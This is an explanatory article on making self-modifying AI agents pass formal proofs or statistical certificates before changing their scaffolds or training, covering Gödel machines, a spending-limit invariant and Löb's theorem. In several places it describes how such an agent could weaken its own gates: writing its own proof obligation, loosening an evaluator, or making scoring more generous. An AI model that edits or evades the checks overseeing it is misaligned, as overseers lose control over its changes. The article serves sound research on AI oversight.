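# Requiring proofs before AI agents change their own code, scaffolds or training pipelines

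## What is a proof-gated change, and what do agents change about themselves?

A proof-gated change is a change to an AI agent, or to the process that trains it, that takes effect only after a small program has checked a formal proof about the change. The proof must establish a property that people specified beforehand, for instance that the agent can never exceed its spending limit, or that the new version cannot open any file the old one couldn't. The idea goes back at least to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will raise its expected reward. The question is now practical because agents built on language models edit their own prompts, tools and code, and the systems that do this mostly accept edits based on test scores.

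### What an agent can change

An agent is a language model plus a program that runs it. The model by itself takes in text and returns text. The program, called the scaffold or, in many papers, the harness, supplies prompts, memory and tools, and calls the model in a loop until the task ends. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) lists permission boundaries among the scaffold's parts, so editing the scaffold can also change the agent's own restraints.

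*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and Σ is the scaffold. It sorts self-improving agents by which of the two changes. An agent may also alter the training pipeline, which consists of the data, code, settings and evaluations that produce the weights.

The Infinity Machine, a research agent from October 2026, is an ordinary case of scaffold editing, and it does not use proofs. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes how one agent reads the records of recent runs and proposes a single edit, touching at most twelve files, to the system's prompts, tools or procedures. A part of the program that the agent cannot write to then scores the edited version on two sets of tasks. It accepts the edit only if neither score drops by more than 0.03 and the running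 cost stays within 1.5 times the old cost. Gains above 0.3 go to a human, presumably because a jump that large suggests a broken scorer. The system made one gated attempt to adopt a playbook it had written for itself, which failed the cost check.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the difference between changing a model's weights and changing its training pipeline. An automated loop proposes a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and trains a copy of the current model with it, and the copy is more accurate. Installing that copy changes the weights, while using the lower learning rate in all future runs changes the pipeline. The pipeline change needs different evidence, because the copy's higher accuracy may be due to a lucky random seed. Somebody would have to repeat the training with different random seeds and compare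 the results.

Scaffolds are ordinary software, which makes them the easiest place to see what a proof involves.

### Specifications, obligations and checkers

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must do or must never do. For example, the instruction "be careful with money" is too vague, but it could be made into the specification "spent ≤ limit" by defining exactly what "spent" and "limit" refer to. Many useful specifications are invariants, which are properties that hold when the program starts and that every permitted step preserves. An invariant therefore holds in every state the program can reach, however long it runs, and proving it doesn't require listing those states. A proof obligation is the exact statement that must be proved before a particular change is accepted.

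The proof checker is the program that reads a complete formal proof and accepts or rejects it. It can be small because it only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. Finding a proof is harder. *ProofCoder* (2026) notes that doing it by hand is slow and takes expertise. There is also no general method. For most interesting classes of program, no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable invariant exists, according to *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020).

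Because of this gap between finding and checking, the author of a proof need not be trustworthy. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an AI agent wrote proofs for Coq, a widely used proof assistant. Coq's checking core examined each attempt and, if it failed, returned the step that failed so the agent could try again, up to thirty times. A bad attempt wasted time but did no other damage.

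A proof's guarantee still depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold in practice but has not itself been proved correct. It always includes the checker, and usually the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. For one agent runtime written in the proof language Lean, *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) lists Lean's kernel and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, some helper programs such as git, a bundle of security certificates and the model provider's interface. The specification also belongs on any such list, because a checker cannot verify that the specified property is the one people wanted.

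### The gate, step by step

A proof gate puts these parts in order.

1. The agent proposes an edit, as a complete new version of the files it wants to change.
2. A program outside the agent's reach combines the specification with the new code and generates the obligation. An agent that could write this statement itself could get any edit through by proving something trivial.
3. Someone or something supplies a proof: the agent, another model, an automated solver, a person.
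4. The checker accepts or rejects it.
5. If it accepts, the gate installs exactly the version that the proof is about. Otherwise the old version keeps running, and the agent may receive the error report and try again.

*ProofPatch* (2026) describes a small working gate of this type for agents that edit files of Lean code. Human reviewers lock the statements they have approved and list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that a proof may use. Without this limit, a proof could establish any statement by assuming it. The model receives the file, a goal and these rules, and returns a full revised file. The model is instructed to leave locked statements alone, but the gate also enforces this by refusing any file in which one has changed, regardless of who changed it.

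Gates that don't use proofs need the same separation. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent revise its internal critics and provisional checks, but gives it no control over the final assessment, including the records behind it.

### A worked example: the spending limit

Agents overspend often enough to make this a realistic case. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed incidents from 21 agent frameworks, including one in which a user reported about $2,150 of unintended charges.

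Take a scaffold that keeps two numbers, *spent* and *limit*. Before each call to the model it works out the most that the call could cost, *c*. If spent + c ≤ limit, it makes the call and adds c to spent. If not, it refuses. Write Inv(s) for "spent ≤ limit in state s", and step(s) for the state that comes after s, where a state includes the pending request and its cost. The obligation is:

**for every state s, if Inv(s) then Inv(step(s)).**

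The proof has two cases. If the call goes ahead, the new total is spent + c, which the scaffold has just checked is within the limit. If the scaffold refuses the call, neither number changes. Since spent starts at zero, it never exceeds the limit.

Now suppose the agent proposes an edit that falls back to a cheaper model, with maximum cost c′, when a call does not fit the budget. The fallback call must pass the same check. The proof gains a third case, which works the same way as the first, and the gate installs the edit, whether or not the cheaper model is any use.

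Suppose instead that the agent wants to run three calls at once. Its new code checks the counter before each call and records the actual cost when the call returns. This code passes any test that makes one call at a time. Khan ran this pattern with a limit of 60 cost units, an estimated maximum of 31 per call and an actual cost of 23. In all 30 trials, the three calls each read a counter of 0, passed the check and together spent 69. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the fault happens but give little evidence of how often it happens in practice. With a single agent, a plain four-line counter never let spending exceed the limit. Even a test with parallel calls would have missed the fault if the limit had been 100, because the calls spent only 69.

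The proof obligation does not depend on which tests someone chooses. A step can now be "admit a call" or "record a cost", so the state has to include calls that the scaffold has admitted but not yet recorded. Suppose the limit is 60, 46 has been spent, and one such call is about to add 23. The invariant holds in this state, but recording the call brings spending to 69 and breaks it. The claim that every step preserves the invariant is therefore false, so no sound proof system can prove it, and the gate refuses the edit.

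The scaffold can fix this by reserving money before the call. *Agent libOS* (2026), a paper on an operating layer for agents, distinguishes a preliminary check, which holds no quota, from a reservation, which does. The scaffold keeps a third number, *reserved*. It admits a call only if spent + reserved + c ≤ limit, and adds c to reserved in the same indivisible step. When the call returns, the scaffold subtracts c from reserved and adds the actual cost to spent.

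This version is safe, but it still fails the original obligation. If the limit is 60, with 50 spent and 31 reserved, the plain invariant holds, but recording a cost of 23 breaks it. The scaffold can never reach that state, but the obligation covers unreachable states too. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) calls such states counterexamples to induction and identifies the main difficulty as finding a stronger property that excludes them. Here that property is spent + reserved ≤ limit. Recording a call removes its reservation c and adds an actual cost no greater than c, so the sum cannot grow, and because reserved is never negative, spent ≤ limit follows. A workable gate would therefore let the agent propose the stronger invariant and hold fixed only the requirement that it implies the original limit. The gate would also have to check that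 the running system satisfies the new invariant at the moment of the switch. A missing proof is thus weak evidence that an edit is bad, because it may only mean that nobody has found the right invariant yet.

The reservation kept Khan's experiment within its spending limit but allowed only one of the three calls, because reserving 31 for each of two calls would exceed the limit of 60. The safety guarantee also assumes that no call costs more than its estimate. Khan warns that this assumption fails for reasoning models, because providers bill for hidden tokens that the output cap does not cover. The bill can then exceed the limit even though the theorem about the scaffold's arithmetic remains true.

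### Four things a proof may claim

Saying that a change has a proof is incomplete without saying what was proved. The claims one could prove about the cheaper-model fallback, for example, differ widely.

| Claim about the change | What someone must prove | Does the fallback qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| It improves the agent | Expected reward is higher with the change than without it | Unknown; it depends on the cheaper model |
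| It preserves an invariant | If Inv(s), then Inv(step(s)), for the new step | Yes, for spent ≤ limit |
| It leaves behaviour the same | Old and new versions respond identically to every input | No; it makes calls that the old version refused |
| It adds no permissions | Whatever the new version may do, the old one could do too | Only if the agent already had access to the cheaper model |

Improvement is the hardest of these to prove, because it depends on the environment the agent will face as well as on its code. Permissions are the easiest, at least when the rules are written in a language designed for analysis, such as Cedar, from Amazon's cloud business AWS. Cedar has no loops, and a tool can translate an old and a new set of rules into formulas and compare them over all possible requests. *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that the tool can definitively decide whether one set permits everything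 that another does, for the part of the language it supports.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example of a tidy-up that went wrong. A photo-sharing service splits one long rule into three short ones that look equivalent, but a new rule against opening private files also locks owners out of their own private photos. This rewrite would fail a gate that requires the same behaviour and pass one that only forbids new permissions.

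The opposite error appears in AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. A shop's agent may apply bulk discounts, except to limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition that narrows the exception to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. This loosens the rules, although the extra condition looks like a tightening. An order for 73 limited-edition items that the old rules blocked now goes through, and the comparison tool reports the new rules as more permissive.

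### Proof beside the other ways of vetting a change

Tests run a program on chosen cases. They can measure things that nobody knows how to specify, such as how well an agent fixes bugs. This is a large part of why self-editing systems rely on them. But tests don't guarantee how the program will behave in other cases.

A type check is a small proof, found automatically by the compiler, about properties built into the language. Khan gave the budget a type whose values code can neither copy nor use twice, and all three translations of the faulty parallel pattern then failed to compile. The types did not prove the spending cap itself, which the program still checked at run time with arithmetic that depended on the cost estimates.

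A statistical certificate is evidence from fresh tests that a change improves a stated score, with a bound on the chance of error. One of the schedules in Wu and colleagues gives the *k*th test an error allowance of δ/(k(k+1)). These allowances add up to δ, so the chance of ever admitting a change that brings no improvement is at most δ. Certificates can therefore support the claim that is hardest to prove, that a change improves performance, but they need a lot of data. Under the admission rule in Wei and colleagues, an edit has to beat the old version by about 12 percentage points when there are 100 comparisons in total, a total error allowance of 5% and 1,000 fresh tasks per round. Certificates also concern averages, so a certified change can still cause rare, ruinous failures.

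Human reviewers can notice problems that the specification doesn't mention, including errors in the specification itself. But they also tire, and AWS cites approval fatigue as a reason not to make them the main control on an agent's actions. Under a proof gate, they would focus less on individual edits and more on the specification, which a person still has to read.

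## Can an agent prove that a change will improve it?

Improvement is the hardest thing to prove about a change, and a Gödel machine must prove it before rewriting itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs for a limited number of time steps and tries to maximize its reward over the remaining steps. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

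### How the Gödel machine works

The machine's program starts with two parts. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for rewrites by generating candidate programs, each called *switchprog*, along with attempted proofs that running them is worthwhile. When a proof succeeds, the machine runs that switchprog, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher or both.

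The machine's proofs start from axioms supplied by its designers. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory. Environment axioms record what the designers know about how the world responds to the machine's outputs, and can specify as little as a set of possible probability distributions. Utility axioms define the goal, usually the expected sum of future rewards, with computation (including the proof search) counted against it. The remaining axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the initial contents of memory, which include the machine's own code. A program can contain instructions for printing its own text, so the axioms can describe the code that contains them without circularity.

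The searcher can extend a proof only in ways that keep it valid, such as adding an axiom or applying an inference rule to earlier lines. One of its instructions is unusual. It reads part of the memory and adds the contents to the proof as a dated observation, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output. The search succeeds when the last line of a proof is a *target theorem*:

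**u(state at time t₁, switch on) > u(state at time t₁, switch off)**

Here u is the expected reward from that moment to the end of the machine's lifetime. "On" means switchprog takes over, and "off" means the current program keeps running and searching for rewrites. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If t₁ arrives too soon, the machine drops the attempt.

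The theorem is demanding because leaving the switch off still allows the machine to change later, so the value of "off" includes every better rewrite the searcher might go on to find. Proving that switching now is better therefore also proves that waiting isn't worth it. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem formally establishes that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. The value of "on" also includes later rewrites, so a change that brought quick rewards but ruined the machine's ability to improve itself would score badly.

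A "globally optimal" rewrite is optimal only compared with what this searcher would otherwise have found from these axioms, so a machine with weak axioms could never rewrite itself and the theorem would still hold. The guarantee also requires the axioms to be true, not just consistent. Consistent axioms can be false, for instance because the designers' description of the environment leaves something out, and from false axioms the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

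Some improvements should be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher and takes a negligible part of the machine's life to install. The machine only has to show that making the rewrite has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either value. He also expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. He illustrates this with an agent that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m. when the shops close at 8:30. The agent doesn't need to work out the best route to prove that it should leave now.

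### Why nobody has built one

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) brought the design closer to something that could be programmed. It restated the target theorem as a comparison between two continuations, where a continuation is whatever a program still has to run. One continuation waits until a set time and then runs switchprog. The other carries on with the scheduler that alternates between solver and searcher. The machine can then run both on a copy of its own state until the comparison is settled or time runs out.

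They also specified that the machine must judge a rewrite by the utility function it has now, not the one it would have after the rewrite. Otherwise a rewrite could pass by making the scoring more generous. They argued that adding a proof searcher to an existing program does no harm, because the searcher takes a fixed share of processor time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss.

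The part that Steunebrink got working was Sleight, a programming system for code that inspects and changes itself. Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him about it in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was collaborating on the project. Code running in Sleight can read and alter its own source, its variables and its record of pending function calls. On an ordinary desktop, it has about 50 million chances a second to interrupt itself and do this. A program can cripple itself this way, but it can't crash the virtual machine it runs on.

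Steunebrink considered self-inspection solved, but not the proofs. He was still trying to encode the rules by which Sleight runs in a form that a program inside Sleight could reason about. He named Löb's theorem, the source of the Löbian obstacle to trusting one's successors, as a possible theoretical hurdle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work. They normally rely on the assumption that their subject does not change, but here the subject would be running code that includes the prover.

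Even if he had finished, the search would still have been hopelessly slow. Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and a program's share shrinks exponentially with its length. In a language with ten instructions, a twenty-instruction program gets 10⁻²⁰ of the time. If that program could write a proof in one second, the searcher might take 10²⁰ seconds to find it, which is more than 200 times the age of the universe. The searcher counts as optimal in theory because this slowdown factor stays the same however hard the task is. The machine may speed up its own searcher, but only after it finds a proof that the change would be an improvement.

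A modern AI prover could replace the blind search but could not supply the environment axioms, which for an agent built on a language model would have to describe its users, the websites it visits and how a change of prompt alters the output of billions of weights. Wu and colleagues agree that the required models and proofs are hard to obtain for complex learning systems, though they think formal reasoning can handle chance well enough. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) survey self-improving systems in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* and find that working systems now use statistical approximations instead of proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named after the Gödel machine but scores its rewrites on benchmarks.

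### Does Rice's theorem rule such proofs out?

Rice's theorem also raises an objection in principle. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. "Performs better than the old version" looks like a property the theorem covers, and Zhang and colleagues prove that improvement is undecidable in general for the self-modifying programs they construct.

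No algorithm can correctly judge every change an agent might make to itself. Suppose an agent that runs forever considers an edit that would make it run some program P to the end and then switch to a better routine. The edit can help if P eventually stops, but if P never stops, the agent hangs. An algorithm that judged every such edit correctly could therefore tell which programs stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

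But a gate can work without judging every edit correctly, as long as it refuses any edit that lacks a proof. It may refuse some good edits too. The agent can then limit itself to programs it can reason about, and no agent needs an edit that waits for an arbitrary program to finish. Schmidhuber writes that his machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power.

Schmidhuber himself replies to Rice differently, arguing that the theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited lifetime meets only a limited number of events. A deadline does get around the construction above, because running P until the deadline shows whether it stops in time, but by then the agent has no time left to use the answer. A limited lifetime makes the question possible to answer but doesn't remove the computation needed to answer it, so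 confinement is the more useful reply.

An agent that requires proofs must give up every change that trials support but that can't be proved useful. For a language-model agent, that probably includes nearly every edit to a prompt. Schmidhuber plays down this limitation by arguing that if a rewrite has no proof of usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either." But engineers routinely adopt changes because they worked in trials. Schmidhuber's own earlier learning programs did the same, keeping a record of their self-modifications and undoing those that had not led to faster reward.

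### Certificates in place of proofs

Wu and colleagues designed the Statistical Gödel Machine to allow useful changes that can't be proved to help. Each change must still pass a check before it is adopted, but the check requires a statistical certificate instead of the proof Schmidhuber required.

Each attempt gets an error allowance, and the allowances add up to at most δ, the limit on the chance of ever accepting a non-improving change. The paper's main theorem states that this limit holds when any candidate that is no better than the current version has at most an α_k chance of passing the *k*th attempt, given everything that has happened so far, where α_k is that attempt's allowance. The proof adds up these chances and doesn't require the attempts to be independent of one another. This matters because every accepted change influences what the agent proposes next.

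With δ = 0.05, the schedule α_k = δ/[k(k+1)] allows 0.025 for the first attempt, about 0.0083 for the second and about 0.00045 for the tenth. Because 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first n terms add up to δ[1 − 1/(n+1)], which is always less than δ.

The protocol lets the agent try out ideas on development data without limit. Once the agent picks a candidate, the gate freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the method of drawing test tasks. It then deducts the attempt's allowance before anyone sees a result. The allowance is not restored if the attempt fails or crashes, and restarting the system must not reset the count. Both versions then run on the same fresh tasks. If the evidence suffices, the gate installs the exact candidate that was tested.

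One proposed test works like a bet. The gate starts with a pot of 1 and, before each comparison, stakes part of it on the candidate doing better. If the candidate is no better, the pot cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. The gate accepts the candidate when the pot reaches that threshold, which is 40 on the first attempt and 2,200 on the tenth. It can check the pot after every comparison. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because checking repeatedly and stopping at a lucky moment would produce too many false positives.

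### What the evidence costs

Wu and colleagues also give a sample size that is sufficient for a simpler test, one that looks at the results only once. If the true gain is μ and the acceptable chance of missing it is β, the gate needs

**n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²**

paired tests. Take a gain of two percentage points, so μ = 0.02, and a 90% chance of detecting it, so β = 0.1. The first factor is 5,000. On the first attempt the two square roots are 1.92 and 1.52, and the answer is about 59,000 tests. On the tenth attempt the first root rises to 2.77 and the answer to about 92,000. The thousandth attempt would need about 158,000, so a long history of attempts raises the price only slowly. Looking for smaller gains raises it much faster, since half the gain takes four times as many tests. Sharper tests can manage with fewer.

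Whether 59,000 tests is a lot depends on what each test involves. Wu and colleagues tried their gate on an image classifier, using 25,000 paired tests per attempt, which took about half a minute on a single graphics card. Training the models took about four hours. The first candidate correctly classified 3,941 images that the old version got wrong, and misclassified 954 that the old version got right, so the gate installed it. The second looked 0.4 points better on the development data, but on fresh draws it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it. For a coding agent, each comparison would require two complete attempts at a programming job.

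Their main simulation used a problem small enough that they could calculate the true effect of every change and count mistakes exactly. A program estimated the integrals of 36 functions, and each proposed change altered how finely it divided the range. The score was the share of functions estimated to within a set tolerance. Screening compared the program with and without the change on eight randomly drawn functions. The table gives the results at the looser tolerance, from 2,000 runs with 40 proposals each.

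| Rule for accepting a change | Runs with at least one non-improving change | Final score | Paired tests per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a test at the 5% level each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then a test under the shrinking allowance | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Refuse everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Careful testing clearly helped here, but it took nearly nine times as many tests to raise the final score by about two points. The shrinking allowance had no visible benefit, because using a plain 5% test every time also led to no mistakes. At the stricter tolerance, screening alone made no mistakes in 2,000 runs and matched the final score of the gated versions with about a third as much testing.

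A second simulation, with artificial gains and losses, did show a difference between the two gates. At most 0.2% of runs contained a non-improving change under the shrinking allowance, compared with 3.4% to 4% under the plain test. But nearly all the extra mistakes were changes with no effect, and harmful changes appeared in at most one run in 2,000. The shrinking allowance also let fewer useful changes through and ended with lower scores. These experiments therefore give little support for the error budget, and the main argument for it is its guarantee, which covers sequences of any length.

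The guarantee can also stop improvement. Wu and colleagues prove that if each attempt can yield only a limited strength of evidence, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, however long the agent runs. This is because the allowances eventually become too small for the evidence to satisfy. Collecting more evidence on later attempts can avoid this.

### Certificates for scaffold changes

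In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) built this kind of gate into SEA, an architecture for agents that change their scaffolds while the underlying model stays frozen. SEA can also adjust how often the agent uses each of several short strategy instructions. Sengupta tested it on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software bugs and hidden tests grade the result. With SEA's mechanisms switched on, GLM 5.2 solved 28 tasks instead of 24, and a GPT model solved 34 instead of 29.

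These results provide little evidence about certificates. Sengupta left the gate for scaffold edits out of the live runs because it took too long, so the gains must come from other mechanisms, such as the agent writing its own tests and using them to guide its search for a fix. Each figure also comes from a single run. Even the larger gain would not qualify for a certificate. In the best case the agent solved five new tasks and lost none, but five wins out of five happen by luck one time in 32, or 3.1%, which exceeds the first allowance of 2.5% under Wu and colleagues' schedule.

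Sengupta also points out that most guarantees about learning assume that the tasks and the evaluator come from outside the agent, whereas a self-changing agent produces much of its own data and may help to produce its own tests. The guarantees may still apply to such an agent, but nobody has shown that they do, and Sengupta leaves the question open.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) addresses a more everyday problem. Agents usually derive their edits from tasks they have failed, and an edit that fixes those tasks may make the agent worse at tasks it used to do well. Let Z be the agent's failure rate, and let δ here be the largest average change the gate allows on the tasks that went well. In the worst case, all of that change is a loss, which lowers the overall score by (1 − Z)δ. The edit is safe to adopt if the gains on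 failed tasks raise the overall score by more than that.

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks and the tolerance is 5 points. The possible loss is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 points. To outweigh that loss, the edit must raise the average score on the failed tasks by more than 3.5/0.3, or about 12 points. The gate uses estimates, so it also requires a margin for error.

This rule limits how far the agent can improve. As the agent gets better, it has fewer failures left to fix, while the loss that the rule has to assume grows. If scores simply count successes, with a tolerance of 5 points and a total estimation error of 2 points, the rule can't approve any change once the agent succeeds on about 93% of tasks. Part of this limit comes from the rule's pessimistic assumption about losses. Cai and colleagues describe another rule that measures a candidate's actual losses and can approve changes past this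 point. The rest of the limit comes from the increasing amount of testing needed to measure smaller gains.

They also construct a case in which an agent adopts a real improvement and can never generate another acceptable one afterwards. A certificate does not account for that loss because it compares only present scores, not whole futures as a Gödel machine's target theorem does.

### Capping what the agent can become

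All these gates test whether a change raises a score. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows that this can be the wrong test even when the agent proves that a change passes it. In the paper's model, an agent makes an edit only after formally proving that the edit immediately raises its utility. But utility depends on the agent's limited evidence, and in the paper's worst case it also includes a bonus for greater capacity, meaning the range of patterns the agent can represent. The agent can therefore have a valid proof for every edit and still lose its ability to learn anything reliable.

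One example is a learner that separates two classes of points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree *d* can fit any labelling of *d* + 1 points, including a random one. Raising the degree never worsens the fit to the data at hand, so the learner can always justify raising it again. Eventually it can fit any finite set of data perfectly, and a perfect fit is no longer evidence of how well it will classify new points.

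The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a guarantee of learning that holds for any source of data if and only if all the classifiers it could reach through its own edits belong to one family with a finite VC dimension. Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough, because families that each have a finite VC dimension can have an infinite one when combined.

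They therefore propose a rule with two gates. The error on held-out data must fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely measurement error and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The factor of two is there because the measurements of the old and new versions could both be off, in opposite directions. The new version must also stay inside a family whose capacity someone capped before looking at the held-out data. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ. An agent that starts at 30% error, in a family whose best member has 10%, can make at most ten such edits if τ is 2 points. (Cai and colleagues also call their rule "Two-Gate", but theirs has no capacity cap.)

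The cap lets the agent reuse the same held-out data for many edits, because ε covers the whole family at once. Wu and colleagues need fresh draws each time. But ε grows with the size of the family, and for a large neural network the cap may also be far too cautious, since such networks often generalise much better than worst-case theory predicts. Wang and colleagues list an open problem: finding a capacity measure that is computable and stays valid when an agent changes several parts of itself at once. Without one, nobody can apply the second gate to a language-model agent that adds tools, memories and planning steps to its own scaffold.

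### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate concerns an average, so an edit that fixes 3% of tasks can earn one even if it also deletes the user's files in one task out of a thousand. Deleting the files lowers the score no more than any other failure. Even if direct tests for this find no deletions in 59,000 tasks, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that they happen less than about once in 20,000 tasks. An agent that handles a million tasks a day could still delete users' files up to 50 times a day. A proof of an invariant, like the one for the spending limit, also covers rare states.

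A certificate also holds only for the conditions of the tests, and a small shift in those conditions can undo it. Suppose an edit has a certified gain of two percentage points in success rate, and then one task in a hundred is replaced by a task of a new kind. In the worst case, the edit had turned failure into success on all the tasks that were replaced and turns success into failure on all the new ones, which reduces the gain to zero. Cai and colleagues handle such drift by subtracting its accumulated size from the guaranteed improvement, which requires knowing how large the drift has been.

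Changes to the evaluator are the most awkward case. Wu and colleagues place the scoring code, the test data and the record of spent allowances in a protected layer that no candidate may modify, and a certificate issued under the old scoring rule cannot authorise a new rule. Wang and colleagues require the same protection for their two gates, because an agent that gains from accepted edits has a reason to loosen the gates that block them. They see a regress, since any gate that guards the first would also need guarding, and they don't claim to have solved it.

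With a statistical gate, an agent improves within a boundary that someone else maintains. Schmidhuber's machine has no such boundary and may replace its proof searcher, its axioms and even its utility function, as long as it first proves that the replacement is better by its present standards. To replace the proof searcher, it must first prove that whatever the new searcher proves will be worth acting on, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

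## Why can a proof-based agent not simply trust an equally strong successor?

If a Gödel machine's new proof searcher works from the same axioms as the old one, the machine can justify relying on it only by proving that those axioms never lead to a false conclusion. No consistent system that includes basic arithmetic can prove this about itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released as a draft in June 2013. The abstract, printed in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013), describes "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Those agents can approve others like themselves, so the design repeats like tiles across a floor. The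 most straightforward version of such an agent runs into a difficulty called the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

### Arithmetic about proofs

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It covers zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction, the rule that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

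PA can also express facts about proofs. Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, and a fixed code turns each string into a number. "This string is a correct proof of that formula" then becomes a statement about two numbers, which a computer can check by calculation. Below, T stands for PA or a stronger system of the same kind. The provability predicate, written □φ, is the statement that some number encodes a correct proof of the formula φ in T.

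The soundness schema for T is a template with one instance for each formula φ:

**if T proves φ, then φ** (in symbols, □φ → φ).

Mathematicians who rely on PA believe that its theorems are true, so they believe every instance of this schema for PA. But an agent that acts only on proofs needs to prove the schema inside PA, not just believe it.

Gödel's second theorem shows that T cannot prove every instance of "if T proves φ, then φ". *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) states the theorem as the claim that no reasonable theory proves its own consistency. A theory is "reasonable" if it is consistent, a program could list its axioms, and it contains a small amount of arithmetic. Let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. The instance is then "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, this amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent, so T cannot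 prove it.

This problem extends to the useful, sensible statements an agent cares about. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the schema for a given statement only if T can prove the statement itself.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

The theorem is short:

**If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.**

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. The instances of the soundness schema that T can prove therefore add no new theorems.

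Löb found the theorem while answering a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which is true but unprovable. Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability is provable. The answer isn't obvious, because neither possibility seems to cause a contradiction. But PA proves that H is equivalent to □H, so it proves that □H implies H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H.

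The proof of Löb's theorem resembles a joke argument that the Open Logic Project's textbook uses to introduce it. Let X be the sentence "If X is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose X is true. Then the conditional holds, and since X is true, Santa Claus exists. So if X is true, then Santa Claus exists, which is exactly what X says. X is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. The argument goes wrong by letting a sentence refer freely to its own truth. Löb's proof instead uses provability, which arithmetic can express.

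It needs three facts about provability:

- *Recording*: if T proves A, then T proves □A. When a proof exists, T can confirm it by calculation.
- *Combining*: T proves that □(A → B) implies (□A → □B). Someone who has a proof of "if A then B" and a proof of A can join them into a proof of B.
- *Repeating*: T proves that □A implies □□A. This is the recording fact again, but proved inside T.

It also needs Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences, which gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". L corresponds to X, and φ to the claim that Santa Claus exists. T proves every line in the middle column below.

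| Line | What T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | This is the assumption of the theorem |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | L was built to make this true |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Recording, applied to one direction of line 2 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Combining, applied to line 3 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Combining again, inside line 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | Repeating |
| 7 | □L → □φ | Line 6 supplies the □□L that line 5 asks for |
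| 8 | □L → φ | Line 7 leads to □φ, and line 1 leads from there to φ |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 2 |
| 10 | □L | Recording, applied to line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 together |

Lines 2 to 7 hold for every φ, true or false. The assumption is first used at line 8, and T proves φ three lines later. If T could prove every instance of the soundness schema, we could take φ to be 0 = 1, and T would be inconsistent.

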